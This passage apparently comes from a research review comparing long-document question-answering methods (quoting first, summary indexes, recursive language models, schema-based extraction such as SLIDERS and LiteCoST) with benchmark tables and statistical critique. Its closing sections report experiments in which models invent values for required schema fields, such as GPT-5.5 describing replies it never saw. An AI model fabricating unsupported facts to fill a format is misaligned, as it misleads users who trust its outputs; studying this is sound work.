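A simple alternative is to have the model copy the relevant passages word for word before answering. For the debt question, it would copy Cedar's line on bank loans and its note on the "senior notes due 2031" before naming a company. The quotations keep the labels, units and qualifications that a table leaves out. The rest of the text also stays in the model's context, so the model may still answer correctly if it fails to quote a relevant passage.

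Anthropic and OpenAI both recommend having the model identify the relevant text before it answers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and its other current models, advises users with long documents to ask for relevant quotations before the task itself, so that the model concentrates on what matters. In its example, the model quotes from a patient's records and appointment history, then lists the information that would help a doctor diagnose the patient. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends word-for-word quotations for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. OpenAI (2025) is less strict. For inputs above about 10,000 tokens, it suggests a short outline of the relevant sections first, and lets the model quote or paraphrase fine details such as dates and clauses.

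The developers' published tests are old. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) describes a multiple-choice test on documents of about 70,000 and 95,000 tokens, assembled from sections of a government publication. Collecting quotations before answering helped Claude Instant 1.2 in every head-to-head comparison. Claude 2 improved from 93.9% to 96.1%, which removed about a third of its errors, but its prompt also included worked examples, so the quotations may account for only part of the improvement. A related technique had a much larger effect on Claude 2.1. Willison (2023) reported that Anthropic raised the model's score on one evaluation from 27% to 98% by starting its reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:".

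An outside test was less encouraging. Li, Verga and colleagues tried a quote-first prompt on Command-R with texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, it scored 46.0%, against 45.9% for answering directly. On SQuAD, whose questions need only one passage, it scored 55.5%, against 59.4%. A likely reason is that the model was bad at quoting. Under a similar prompt that asked for supporting facts, 61% of the sentences it produced on HotpotQA were not in the text, though some may have been paraphrases. After the researchers trained the model to retrieve real sentences, that share fell to 0.3% and the model scored 76.7%, against 68.3% for a version trained to answer directly. This suggests that quoting can improve answers considerably, but only if the model quotes sentences that are in the text.

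More recent models benefit unevenly from a similar method. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) had models list the numbers of the lines that supported an answer before giving it. One question asked which character could not eat brandade, a fish dish, when the only clue was a line saying that Stuart had been vegan for years. On texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points over a prompt that asked for the answer alone, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B gained nothing. On an easier synthetic test, the models already scored close to 100%, so they showed no measurable gain. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could decline to answer, so the line numbers may not account for the whole improvement.

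The model can still leave out evidence. When Banerjee and colleagues gave each question two relevant lines, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 65% of the time and the other only 21%, while GPT-5 cited both at least 95% of the time. Software can guarantee that a citation points to a real passage, as a feature from Anthropic does, but that doesn't ensure the model cites every relevant passage. Choosing the right passages is also hard. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that extract word-for-word answers from research papers, comparing their selections with those of human experts. The best, a small specialised model, reached a word-level F1 of 53.6, and the best large language model reached 48.7.

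Quotations also leave most of the task to the model, which still has to convert the units and add the figures. With hundreds of companies, the list of quotations would run into the aggregation bottleneck.

### A plain-text index

Pham's own proposal is an index of short summaries, which a model builds once for each document and then uses for every question. The top level is a summary of the whole document. The next level is a set of categories, such as characters and events for a film script, and each category contains entries with a few fields, such as a character's role and relationships. The model chooses the categories and fields after reading the document.

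The model fills the index by reading chunks of about 30,000 characters. The chunks overlap by 2,000 characters so that a passage cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next. If two chunks give different values for a field, the index keeps both, so anyone who asked would see the conflict between BioLargo's 1,740 and 1,663. SLIDERS would try to choose between them. The index also records where in the source each value came from.

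To answer a question, the system starts at the top, follows the summaries that seem most relevant, and can move sideways or back up if a branch isn't useful. If the pages it reaches don't contain the answer, it goes to the most relevant part of the original document. This partly answers the objection about permanent loss, but it works only if the system detects that something is missing, and a summary that mentions Cedar's bank loans but not its bond might look complete.

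Pham tested the index with GPT-5 on 295 questions about ten film scripts:

| Method | Answers judged correct | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DocETL, which processes the text in chunks for each question | 57.3% | 12.1 million |
| Plain-text index | 55.9% | 3.3 million |
| Direct reading | 52.9% | 12.0 million |
| Best of three retrieval methods | 43.7% | not compared here |

The top three are too close to rank with confidence, since the index beat direct reading by only about nine questions. The token saving is clearer, although the abstract gives it as 40% and the totals work out to 73%. Building the index took 2.1 million of its 3.3 million tokens, so by these figures it saves tokens over direct reading only after about six questions per film and would be a poor choice for a single question.

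The index still has some structure, because its entries have named fields much like those of a table. The main difference is that the fields hold prose, so they can record motives and relationships that a numeric column couldn't hold, but a program can't reliably sort them or add them up. Pham tested only film scripts, so the results may not carry over to company accounts.

### Recursive language models

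Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the whole text but don't put it in the model's context. They store it as a variable in a programming environment, and the model initially sees only basic information about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces, and call a language model on any piece. It sees shortened results, writes more code if necessary, and finally returns an answer. For the debt question, the code might look like this:

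```
for company, pages in reports.items():
    hits = [p for p in pages if re.search("loan|bond|notes due", p)]
    debts[company] = llm_query("List all borrowings with units:\n"
                               + "\n".join(hits))
```

The variable `debts` is a rough intermediate structure, but the model can still search the original reports. If the first search missed a company's "debentures", the model could add the word and run the code again. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab contrast keeping the reports available with compaction, the common practice of summarising earlier text when the context fills up, which assumes that some details are safe to forget.

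In tests, the recursive model used GPT-5 to direct the work and the smaller GPT-5-mini to handle the pieces. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line of a 131,000-token text, it scored 56%, against 44% for direct reading. On a harder version that requires comparing pairs of entries, it scored 58 against 0.1. The gain on OOLONG depended on the calls to the second model, since code alone scored only 36%. These calls mattered less on questions that needed only a few documents out of 1,000. The recursive model scored 91% on those questions, but a coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94%, so most of the benefit may come from keeping the text outside the context.

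A follow-up paper, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), argues that these results arise because each call works on a short, familiar kind of input even when the whole task is new. After training on short tasks, the paper's recursive model improved on tasks 2 to 64 times longer, and it improved more than the same model without the programming environment. Advocates of extraction give much the same reason for reading one report at a time, but the recursive method gets this benefit without a schema.

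Recursive models are less predictable. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that a typical run cost less than direct reading, but the average cost was higher because some runs continued for a long time without finding an answer. Their version was slow because it made its calls one after another. Weaker models wrote code with syntax errors, and some returned a plan instead of a final answer. Readers can inspect the code and intermediate results, but these take a different form each time, and following them requires understanding the program. Joshi and colleagues also found recursive models less accurate than SLIDERS in their own tests.

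### Reading everything with a stronger model

The remaining option is to leave out the intermediate steps and rely on a better model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* presents the model's 1-million-token context as a way to analyse long document collections in a single request. The three example reports would take up about a quarter of that context, by Willison's rule of thumb that 500 pages is about 200,000 tokens. The 100 company filings that Joshi and colleagues used would still be far too long.

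Direct reading keeps everything, including the connection between a passage and its document. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with sets of 11 research papers and questions that identified a paper only by an author's surname or a few words of its title. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, direct reading scored 5 to 13 points higher than the best form of RAG on the same papers. The test had only 38 answerable questions and didn't include extracted tables, so it supports keeping documents whole but doesn't show that reading them works better than extraction.

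A larger context doesn't guarantee that the model can use the text in it. The pairs test on which GPT-5 scored 0.1 used only 32,000 tokens, far below the model's limit. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, which may do better. Even so, the model must process the whole text again for each new question, and its answer is hard to check unless it cites pages.

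## Does accuracy rise, and is the structure the cause?

Systems that extract evidence before answering often score higher than the same model reading the documents directly. The gains are large on questions that combine many facts, and small or negative on questions that need only one. It is harder to show that the structure causes the gains, because these systems also read the documents in pieces, call models many more times, and often leave the arithmetic to a program.

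### LiteCoST on Loong

Liang and colleagues had four models answer all 1,600 Loong questions, once from the documents and once from structures that LiteCoST built with GPT-4o. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| Model that answers | From documents | From structures | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 43.29 | 55.70 | 12.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.25 | 58.02 | 8.77 |
| GPT-4o | 53.47 | 62.51 | 9.04 |
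| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.85 | 57.32 | 8.47 |

All four models are from 2024 and are now well out of date. Their perfect rates, the share of answers with full marks, rose less, by 4 to 10 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate went from 26% to 30%, which means much of the improvement was in partial credit.

The comparison gives the structures some advantages. GPT-4o did the extraction in every row, so the other models had its help, which may explain why Qwen2-72B gained the most. Three of the models were also limited to 128,000 tokens when reading the documents directly, a limit LiteCoST avoids by extracting from one document at a time.

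A more serious problem is that the system may have had access to the reference answers. LiteCoST's verification step uses them to decide whether a structure needs another attempt, although the prompt for filling the table contains only the schema and the text. Liang and colleagues write that they curated the Loong structures "through our LiteCoST framework", which as they describe it includes this check. If they left the check on, LiteCoST could retry the questions it got wrong, while direct reading had one attempt. GPT-4o would therefore probably gain less than nine points in practice.

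### LiteCoST on LongBench

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues includes extractors that work without reference answers. It uses 200 questions from each of four datasets in LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks. NarrativeQA covers stories and films, Qasper covers research papers, and HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several Wikipedia passages. The F1 scores here measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference.

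Liang and colleagues compare structures with direct reading in one table and compare different extractors in another. GPT-4o gives the final answer in both, so the results can be compared across the two tables.

| What GPT-4o answers from | NarrativeQA | Qasper | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents | 32.59 | 46.80 | 70.93 | 67.75 |
| Structures from GPT-4o, full LiteCoST procedure | 35.09 | 49.28 | 73.47 | 72.98 |
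| Structures from GPT-4o, plain prompt | 28.68 | 43.39 | 67.68 | 68.29 |
| Structures from the fine-tuned 7B model | 30.40 | 44.64 | 68.39 | 65.73 |

Plain extraction by GPT-4o scored lower than direct reading on three of the four sets. The fine-tuned 7B model, the version people would run, scored 2 to 2.5 points lower on all four. Differences of that size on 200 questions could be chance, but they were all in the same direction. Only the full procedure beat direct reading. It scored 5.7 points higher on average than the plain prompt, and the gain could have come from its step-by-step instructions or its access to reference answers. On Loong's finance questions, the step-by-step instructions improved GPT-4o's structures by only about 3 points.

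These texts are also fairly short, averaging between 3,600 and 18,400 words, so GPT-4o had less trouble reading them directly than it would have with several annual reports.

Liang and colleagues also report that their 7B model slightly surpassed GPT-4o on Loong's finance questions, scoring 79.93 against 79.32. Both models were tested as extractors, and GPT-4o answered from the structures in both cases. The result shows that a small model can replace a large one for extraction, but not that using either model's structures beats reading the documents directly.

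### SLIDERS on texts that fit in the context

Joshi and colleagues tested SLIDERS on Loong and two other benchmarks. All three use documents short enough for GPT-4.1 to read directly. One of them, FinanceBench (2023), has 150 questions about public companies. Each question needs one filing of up to 363,000 tokens, and some require a calculation.

Oolong, a 2025 benchmark, tests aggregation. In its synthetic part, Oolong-Synth, each text is a long list of items from a classification dataset. The model has to label the items and then combine the labels, for example to count how many of several thousand messages are spam. A numerical answer gets partial credit if it is close. Joshi and colleagues used texts of 256,000 tokens.

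Joshi, Shethia and colleagues (2026), in *SLIDERS*, a revised version of their paper, report these scores:

| System | FinanceBench | Loong | Oolong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct reading | 82.00 | 76.74 | 45.56 | 68.10 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, SLIDERS | 89.67 | 78.57 | 64.67 | 77.64 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, direct reading | 84.67 | 74.78 | 24.89 | 61.45 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, SLIDERS | 82.10 | 75.70 | 68.00 | 75.27 |

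The average gain with GPT-4.1 is 9.54 points. The first version of the paper reported a smaller gain of 6.87 points (75.56 versus 68.69), but those averages do not match that version's scores on the three benchmarks.

Averaging across benchmarks makes the improvement look more general than it is. Oolong accounts for two-thirds of the gain with GPT-4.1 and all of it with Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 improved by 43 points on Oolong but by less than 1 on Loong. On FinanceBench, using SLIDERS lowered Qwen3.5's score by the equivalent of about four questions and raised GPT-4.1's by about eleven.

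The gain on Loong is also uncertain. The first version of the paper by Joshi and colleagues lists only 50 Loong questions but reports a p-value below 0.005 on every benchmark, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference. For a gain of 1.83 points on 50 questions to reach that p-value, the per-question differences between the two systems would need a standard deviation of less than 4.5 points, which is hard to believe when the difference on a single question can be as large as 100 points.

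The judge probably didn't inflate the FinanceBench result. Joshi and colleagues checked 50 answers from each system by hand and found that the judge had wrongly failed four SLIDERS answers and wrongly passed none. For direct reading, it had wrongly failed three and wrongly passed two.

### Collections too large to read at once

The two largest test sets are too long for a model to read directly. WikiCeleb100 has 22 questions about 100 Wikipedia articles on celebrities, with 3.9 million tokens in total. FinQ100 has 25 questions about quarterly filings from 100 companies, with 36 million tokens.

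| System | WikiCeleb100 | FinQ100 |
|---|---|---|
| SLIDERS with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 78.91 | 55.22 |
| SLIDERS with Qwen3.5-122B | 76.92 | 60.18 |
| Recursive model with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | 59.80 | 28.00 |
| LongRAG, which retrieves longer passages, with GPT-4.1 | 43.20 | 28.87 |

These differences are large, and SLIDERS achieved them with older models than the recursive system used. But Joshi and colleagues built both test sets themselves, and the sets have so few questions that each question is worth 4 or 5 points. The questions also suit a database, since one set is about when celebrities made their debuts and the other is about companies' long-term borrowing.

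SLIDERS received only one question from each set before it built its database, then used that database to answer the rest. It can therefore handle some questions it wasn't given in advance, at least when they stay on the same topic. Reusing the database also reduces the cost. Answering all 22 celebrity questions cost $13.10, while Joshi and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would cost $171.60 if it could read all the articles for each question. They consider the 55% that SLIDERS scored on company filings too low for use without human review.

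The ranking was similar on BrowseComp+, a test of research questions with evidence spread over many documents. SLIDERS scored 90% and a recursive model with GPT-5 scored 80%. Of the 15 wrong answers from SLIDERS, eight came from mistakes in reasoning about the finished table and five from failing to build the right table.

### The effect of reading in pieces

An ablation can help to separate the structure from the rest of a system. Joshi and colleagues removed parts of SLIDERS and tested it on a sample of 220 questions:

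| Version | FinanceBench | Loong | Oolong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80.00 | 84.37 | 64.67 |
| Without chunking | 70.00 | 79.72 | 40.00 |
| Without reconciliation | 76.70 | 82.84 | 62.42 |
| Without reconciliation or SQL | 70.00 | 84.45 | 58.62 |

Without chunking, the model had to fill the table from the whole text at once. Its score on Oolong fell by almost 25 points to 40.00, below the 45.56 that GPT-4.1 scored by reading the text directly. The schema and SQL gave no advantage on Oolong unless the model also read the text in pieces.

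Removing both reconciliation and SQL, so that a model answered from the raw table, lowered scores by 10 points on FinanceBench and 6 on Oolong but did not lower them on Loong. Reconciliation matters far more with large collections. Joshi and colleagues found that removing it lowered the score from 78.91 to 60.50 on WikiCeleb100 and from 55.22 to 35.81 on FinQ100.

The ablations don't isolate the effect of the structure, because none has the same models write free-text notes on the same chunks instead of filling in fields. The closest evidence is a comparison of schemas by Joshi and colleagues. With schemas from GPT-4.1, which averaged 3.3 fields per question, the average Loong score was 80.97. With schemas from GPT-5, which averaged 13.3 fields, it was 78.89. The detail of the schema made little difference, but every version had a schema, so the comparison doesn't show whether having one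 improves accuracy.

DocETL's results show that chunks and a schema are not enough by themselves to raise accuracy. DocETL extracts records from each chunk and then has a model combine them in one pass. Joshi and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1, the same chunk size as SLIDERS, and a new schema for each question. It averaged 62.45 on the three benchmarks, compared with 68.10 for direct reading. It scored 3 points higher than direct reading on Oolong but 19 points lower on FinanceBench. The comparison may understate DocETL's accuracy, because Joshi and colleagues had spent much more effort refining their own system than configuring DocETL.

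Chain of Agents, which uses chunks but no schema, did even worse, averaging 47.62 and scoring only 17.11 on Oolong. A model reads the chunks in order and passes a running summary from each to the next. Because the model rewrites the summary at every step, it can easily lose a count, so this isn't a clean test of prose against records. Separate notes on each chunk would be a fairer test.

The 2024 StructRAG experiments come closer to separating the two effects. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2-72B on Loong with the router choosing a structure for each question, and then with the same structure for every question.

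| Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the router | 60.38 |
| Plain chunks only | 53.92 |
| Tables only | 49.66 |
| Chosen at random | 45.33 |
| Catalogues only | 33.26 |
| Algorithms only | 32.32 |
| Graphs only | 22.71 |

Plain passages worked better than every fixed structure, including tables. An unsuitable structure was worse than none, and most structures were unsuitable for most questions.

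The version with plain chunks still reads one document at a time and splits the question into simpler ones. Comparing it with direct reading therefore shows how much those two steps contribute without a table or graph.

| Input length (tokens) | Direct reading | Plain chunks | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 60.11 | 64.97 | 69.43 |
| 50,000–100,000 | 45.71 | 52.17 | 60.95 |
| 100,000–200,000 | 35.94 | 53.18 | 57.92 |
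| 200,000–250,000 | 28.92 | 44.24 | 51.42 |

Plain chunks account for more than two-thirds of the improvement over direct reading in the two longer bands and about half in the two shorter ones. Choosing a suitable structure added between 4 and 9 points in each band, which is less than a comparison with direct reading alone would suggest.

The benefit also depends on the model that builds the structure. StructRAG scored 49.68 on Loong's finance questions when Liang and colleagues ran its first two steps with the much smaller Qwen2-7B. The score was 62.10 when the same model used a plain extraction prompt instead. GPT-4o gave the final answers in both cases.

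### Changing only the format

*BatchDAG* (Walia, 2026) provides the most direct test of structured intermediate results. The BatchDAG system is a commercial product that answers questions about company records, such as whether salespeople discussed price in each of their meetings. It plans a series of database queries, searches and analyses, and passes the results between them as rows of JSON, a text format with named fields. Walia ran 12 queries this way, then reran them with prose summaries in place of the rows.

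| Average per query | JSON rows | Prose summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| Answer quality, from 1 to 5 | 2.42 | 2.08 |
| Model calls | 25.4 | 39.5 |

The JSON version produced 27% fewer unsupported claims, with a p-value of 0.107. If the format had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 9 fewer unsupported claims per query with JSON to about 1 more, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or no benefit.

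An experiment with twelve queries can reliably detect only a large and consistent effect. If the true difference is four claims and queries vary as much as these did, an experiment would need a little over 30 queries for an 80% chance of reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance. The quality scores are also inconclusive. JSON scored higher on three queries and tied on nine. If both formats were equally likely to win each of those three queries, JSON would win all three one time in eight. In the main comparison in Walia's paper, the JSON version scored 3.74 on the same 12 queries, which is 1.32 points higher than it scored here. That gap between two scores for the same format is larger than the 0.33-point gap between the two formats.

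Even a clear advantage for JSON could come from completeness rather than named fields, because the JSON rows carried their data forward in full, whereas a summary leaves things out. Extra computation can't explain the advantage, because the prose version made 56% more model calls. Walia attributes the extra calls to later steps having to recover lost information. Walia works for the company that sells BatchDAG.

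### Letting a program do the arithmetic

Having a program do the calculations can help even when the model already has all the evidence. *TableRouter* (2026) describes a test with 45 questions about long tables, nearly all of them counting questions. The models received every relevant row, and in one version they also received computed statistics such as the count, sum and mean.

The statistics gave Qwen2.5-7B 18 more correct answers and Llama-3.1-8B 15 more. Because the newer Qwen3.5-9B already did much better with the rows alone, it gained only three, which could be chance. The statistics usually included the answer, so the test measures how much a correct calculation helps, not whether a model would request the right one. These results suggest that SQL matters most for weaker models, at least when the rows fit in 2,000 tokens, as they did here. Counting thousands of records without a program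 would be much harder.

### The extra computation

Direct reading takes one model call, while an extraction system may make dozens or hundreds, so some of its advantage could come from the extra computation. A fair test would give direct reading the same amount of computation, for example by running it several times on the same documents and taking the most common answer. None of the comparisons of LiteCoST, StructRAG or SLIDERS with direct reading did this.

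The cost difference is smaller than you would expect from the number of calls. SLIDERS cost an average of $0.76 per question in Joshi and colleagues' tests, partly because it used the inexpensive GPT-4.1-mini for extraction. Their estimates for GPT-4.1 imply a price of $2 per million tokens, so reading a 256,000-token text once would cost about $0.51. But SLIDERS was much slower, taking two to three minutes per question.

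Extra model calls do not guarantee a better answer. Recursive models make many calls without a fixed schema. Using the same GPT-4.1 models as SLIDERS, they averaged 61.38 on the three benchmarks, below direct reading. They beat direct reading only on Oolong, scoring 52.00 against 45.56. Even with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, they averaged 66.46.

A test from September 2026 used a stronger model and recorded the costs. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, compared ways of giving GPT-5.6-sol access to long texts. On Oolong-Synth they found:

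| Method | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 64% | $0.69 |
| Recursive model | 78% | $3.70 |
| mini-swe-agent | 86% | $0.22 |

The simple coding agent mini-swe-agent keeps the text in files and works on it with scripts. It was 22 points more accurate than direct reading at about a third of the cost, so the gain did not come from spending more. The agent has no required schema, but its scripts can store labels in a list and count them, which is close to building a table. This result supports working through a text piece by piece and calculating with code, but it doesn't show that designing a schema first is necessary.

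Pham and colleagues also created four harder tasks, on which GPT-5.6-sol averaged 60% with direct reading and 68% with its best agent. Weaker models gained much more, with Qwen3.8-27B rising from 0% to 38.5% and GLM-5.3 from 9.5% to 42.5%. This fits the argument in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* that dividing the work helps less as models get better at reading long inputs.

By late 2026, GPT-4.1 is also a weak baseline because it answers without the long reasoning that newer models do first. On Oolong-Synth, *TrajLong* (2026) reports scores of 78.17 for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 68.00 for GPT-OSS-120B. SLIDERS with GPT-4.1 scored 64.67, though the texts may have differed in length. Frontier models have not mastered the benchmark, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). In that paper, a small open model trained to manage its own context matched GPT-5.4 reading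 directly on texts of more than 40,000 tokens. The most useful next experiment would compare SLIDERS using a current reasoning model with the same model reading directly on an equal budget.

### Which questions benefit

The overall scores hide large differences between types of question. For GPT-4o, the LiteCoST results on Loong break down as follows:

| Task | From documents | From structures | Perfect rate |
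|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight locating | 73.95 | 62.11 | 62% → 33% |
| Comparison | 50.50 | 63.27 | 28% → 41% |
| Clustering | 44.29 | 68.06 | 9% → 29% |
| Chain of reasoning | 57.05 | 53.52 | 28% → 22% |

Aggregation benefits most. All four models in that experiment gained between 21 and 25 points on clustering, which required sorting evidence from many documents into groups. Gains on comparison varied more, from less than 1 point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to almost 13 for GPT-4o. Stronger models can also benefit. One task from Pham and colleagues is to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the others, and they suggest organising the statements into a table or graph as an efficient approach. GPT-5.6-sol found exactly the right set 44% of the time by direct reading and every time with the coding agent mini-swe-agent. With OpenCode, another coding agent, it found the set only 10% of the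 time, so access to tools was not enough to improve accuracy.

Some kinds of aggregation remain difficult. On Oolong, SLIDERS scored 100% on questions about timelines and 80% on questions about users, but only about 60% on counting questions, which depend on labelling every item correctly.

Extraction is often a poor choice for lookup questions. In the LiteCoST experiment, the perfect rate on spotlight questions fell for all four models, although the average score rose slightly for two of them. A table of many values adds little when the question is about only one, and the system fails if the extractor misses that value, as happened with CirTran's receivables. Ordinary retrieval can do better. Li and colleagues report scores of 73.69 for RAG and 68.62 for StructRAG on spotlight questions with 100,000 to 200,000 tokens of text. The main exception is FinanceBench, where SLIDERS improved GPT-4.1's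 score on single filings, though not Qwen3.5's.

Results are mixed on questions that require judgement. On Loong, SLIDERS did worse than direct reading only on the Chinese legal cases, where it scored 59.9%, compared with 74.8% to 91.3% in the other domains. The legal task is to label each case, and the documents are usually under 16,000 tokens, so reading them in pieces doesn't help. Joshi and colleagues also list questions that need subjective judgement as a common source of the system's errors.

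Judging whether a passage meets a condition can cause similar trouble. In another task from Pham and colleagues, the model has to find everyone in a set of documents who fits a description. For example, liking watermelon counts as enjoying fruit, but owning a watermelon-scented candle does not. GPT-5.6-sol was right 58% of the time when it read the documents directly, 44% as a recursive model and 42% with mini-swe-agent.

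On the medical benchmark MedEvidence, by contrast, Joshi and colleagues report a score of 71.5 for SLIDERS and 66.2 for GPT-5 answering in one step. The questions come from the conclusions of 100 systematic reviews, which weigh the results of several studies. These conclusions take judgement, but they rest on facts that fit in a table, such as how many patients each study had and what happened to them. Extraction may therefore help with a judgement when the evidence consists of separate facts, and hurt when the answer depends on how a passage is worded.

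## Does a required field make a model invent a value?

A schema has the same fields for every document, even when a document lacks the information to fill some of them. The example table has a column for bonds, but Alder Foods' report doesn't mention any. The model can write null if the schema allows it. If the column accepts only numbers, the model has to either break the format or enter a figure that the report doesn't support. Even zero would be unsupported, because the report doesn't say that there are no bonds.

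In the most direct test of this, most models invented a value. Providing an escape value solves the problem for some models, but others don't use it, especially the small ones people choose for their low running cost.

### Why a format might lead to invention

While building SLIDERS, Joshi and colleagues noticed that hallucination was common when a chunk contained nothing about a field, and that strict types seemed to make it worse. They suspect that training favours following the structure over leaving out unsupported facts. Usman (2026) gives much the same explanation in *PhantomFill*, arguing that developers train models to treat a format as a strict rule and admitting ignorance as a preference, so models follow the format when the two conflict. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it directly, which would require training models in different ways.

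Constrained decoding can cause invention more mechanically. At each step, the model gives every possible token *v* a probability *p*(*v*). If *V* is the set of tokens that the schema allows, the decoder blocks all the others and rescales the rest:

*q*(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / (sum of *p*(*u*) over all *u* in *V*)

Suppose a model has to describe the mood of a discussion it can't see. It gives 90% of its probability to various ways of saying there is no evidence, 6% to "positive" and 4% to "mixed". If the field accepts only moods, the decoder discards the 90%. The model then writes "positive" 60% of the time and "mixed" 40% of the time, although in prose it would have abstained 90% of the time.

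Allowing the value "insufficient evidence" might not help much. If only 2 of those 90 percentage points were on that exact phrase, its share after rescaling would be 2/(2 + 6 + 4), or about 17%.

### PhantomFill

Usman tested thirteen models on questions designed to have no answer. The main set has 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. The models had to describe the reaction. Since they couldn't see any replies, any specific description was fabricated, so a program could score the structured answers. An LLM judge scored the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time.

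Each model answered in three formats:

- a few sentences of prose
- JSON with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient evidence" or null
- JSON with required fields and no escape value, including a sentiment from a fixed list and a minimum number of themes

The input and question stayed the same. The table shows the share of trials in which each model fabricated something, with 40 trials per cell (53 for Opus in the two JSON formats).

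| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
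| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. All but one of its prose answers stated that it had no reply data. With required fields, it invented a reaction in every trial, for example by calling opinion "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it did not have. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of invention are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields.

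The evidence that a required field *causes* invention comes mainly from GPT-5.5, with smaller increases for Gemma 4 e4B and Mistral. Ten of the thirteen models reached a 100% fabrication rate with required fields, but that figure overstates the format's effect because eight of the nine open models (the ones below Haiku in the table) already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers. Sonnet fabricated slightly less often in JSON than in prose.

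The 100% figures also partly reflect the design. When the format allows no honest answer, a model can avoid fabricating only by breaking the format, so this part of the test measures how willing a model is to break it. Haiku did so in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials, while Sonnet fabricated in 90%. Sonnet is larger than Haiku, so size doesn't explain the pattern, and Usman concludes that resistance to fabricating depends on training. That may be right, but Usman had no information about how Anthropic's training of the three models differed.

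An escape value can also increase fabrication. Haiku fabricated values in 58% of trials when the schema had an escape value and in none when it didn't, apparently because without one it refused to fill in a form that it couldn't complete honestly.

### Closed lists, free text and refusals

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets with details such as priority and number of earlier contacts, but with no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials. These figures count a record as fabricated if any field is, and the individual fields differed widely:

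| Required field | Type | Trials with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List of text | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 could write in the quote field that no quote was available. The sentiment field didn't allow this, so the model entered values such as "frustrated", which it inferred from a high priority and three earlier contacts. This guess has some basis, unlike an invented €60 million of bonds, but a reader who sees only the field can't tell the difference. A numeric column can't hold a disclaimer either, but Usman didn't test one, so we don't know whether models would invent an amount of money as readily as a sentiment.

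None of the Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets, not even Sonnet. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so they weren't refusing everything. Usman suggests that models may be trained to treat inventing a customer's words as worse than describing a crowd. The required quotation may also have made it more obvious that filling in the field would be fabrication. A model's behavior on one kind of document is a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

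Refusals can cause problems too. Haiku and Sonnet responded to the required ticket fields with prose, which would crash a program expecting JSON. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which a program could at least detect. In the whole experiment, only GPT-5.5 with an escape value avoided both fabrication and format errors. In a table of company debts, if a model rejected Alder's whole row because the bond figure was missing, the analyst would also lose the correct figure of €412 million in bank loans.

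Telling the model not to guess is less reliable than changing the schema. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. When fields were required, the same instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which stayed at 100%. It eliminated fabrication for Phi-4, which returned null in every field. There were only ten trials per model, but a change from 100% to 0% is unlikely to be due to chance.

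### When models ignore the escape value

The models in these tests were only asked for JSON, so they may not have treated the escape value as a real option. Usman therefore repeated the test with constrained decoding on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The decoder allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in every field, but all five models fabricated in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used the escape value for the sentiment, themes or sample reaction. Two models used it for how controversial the post was, 12 times in total.

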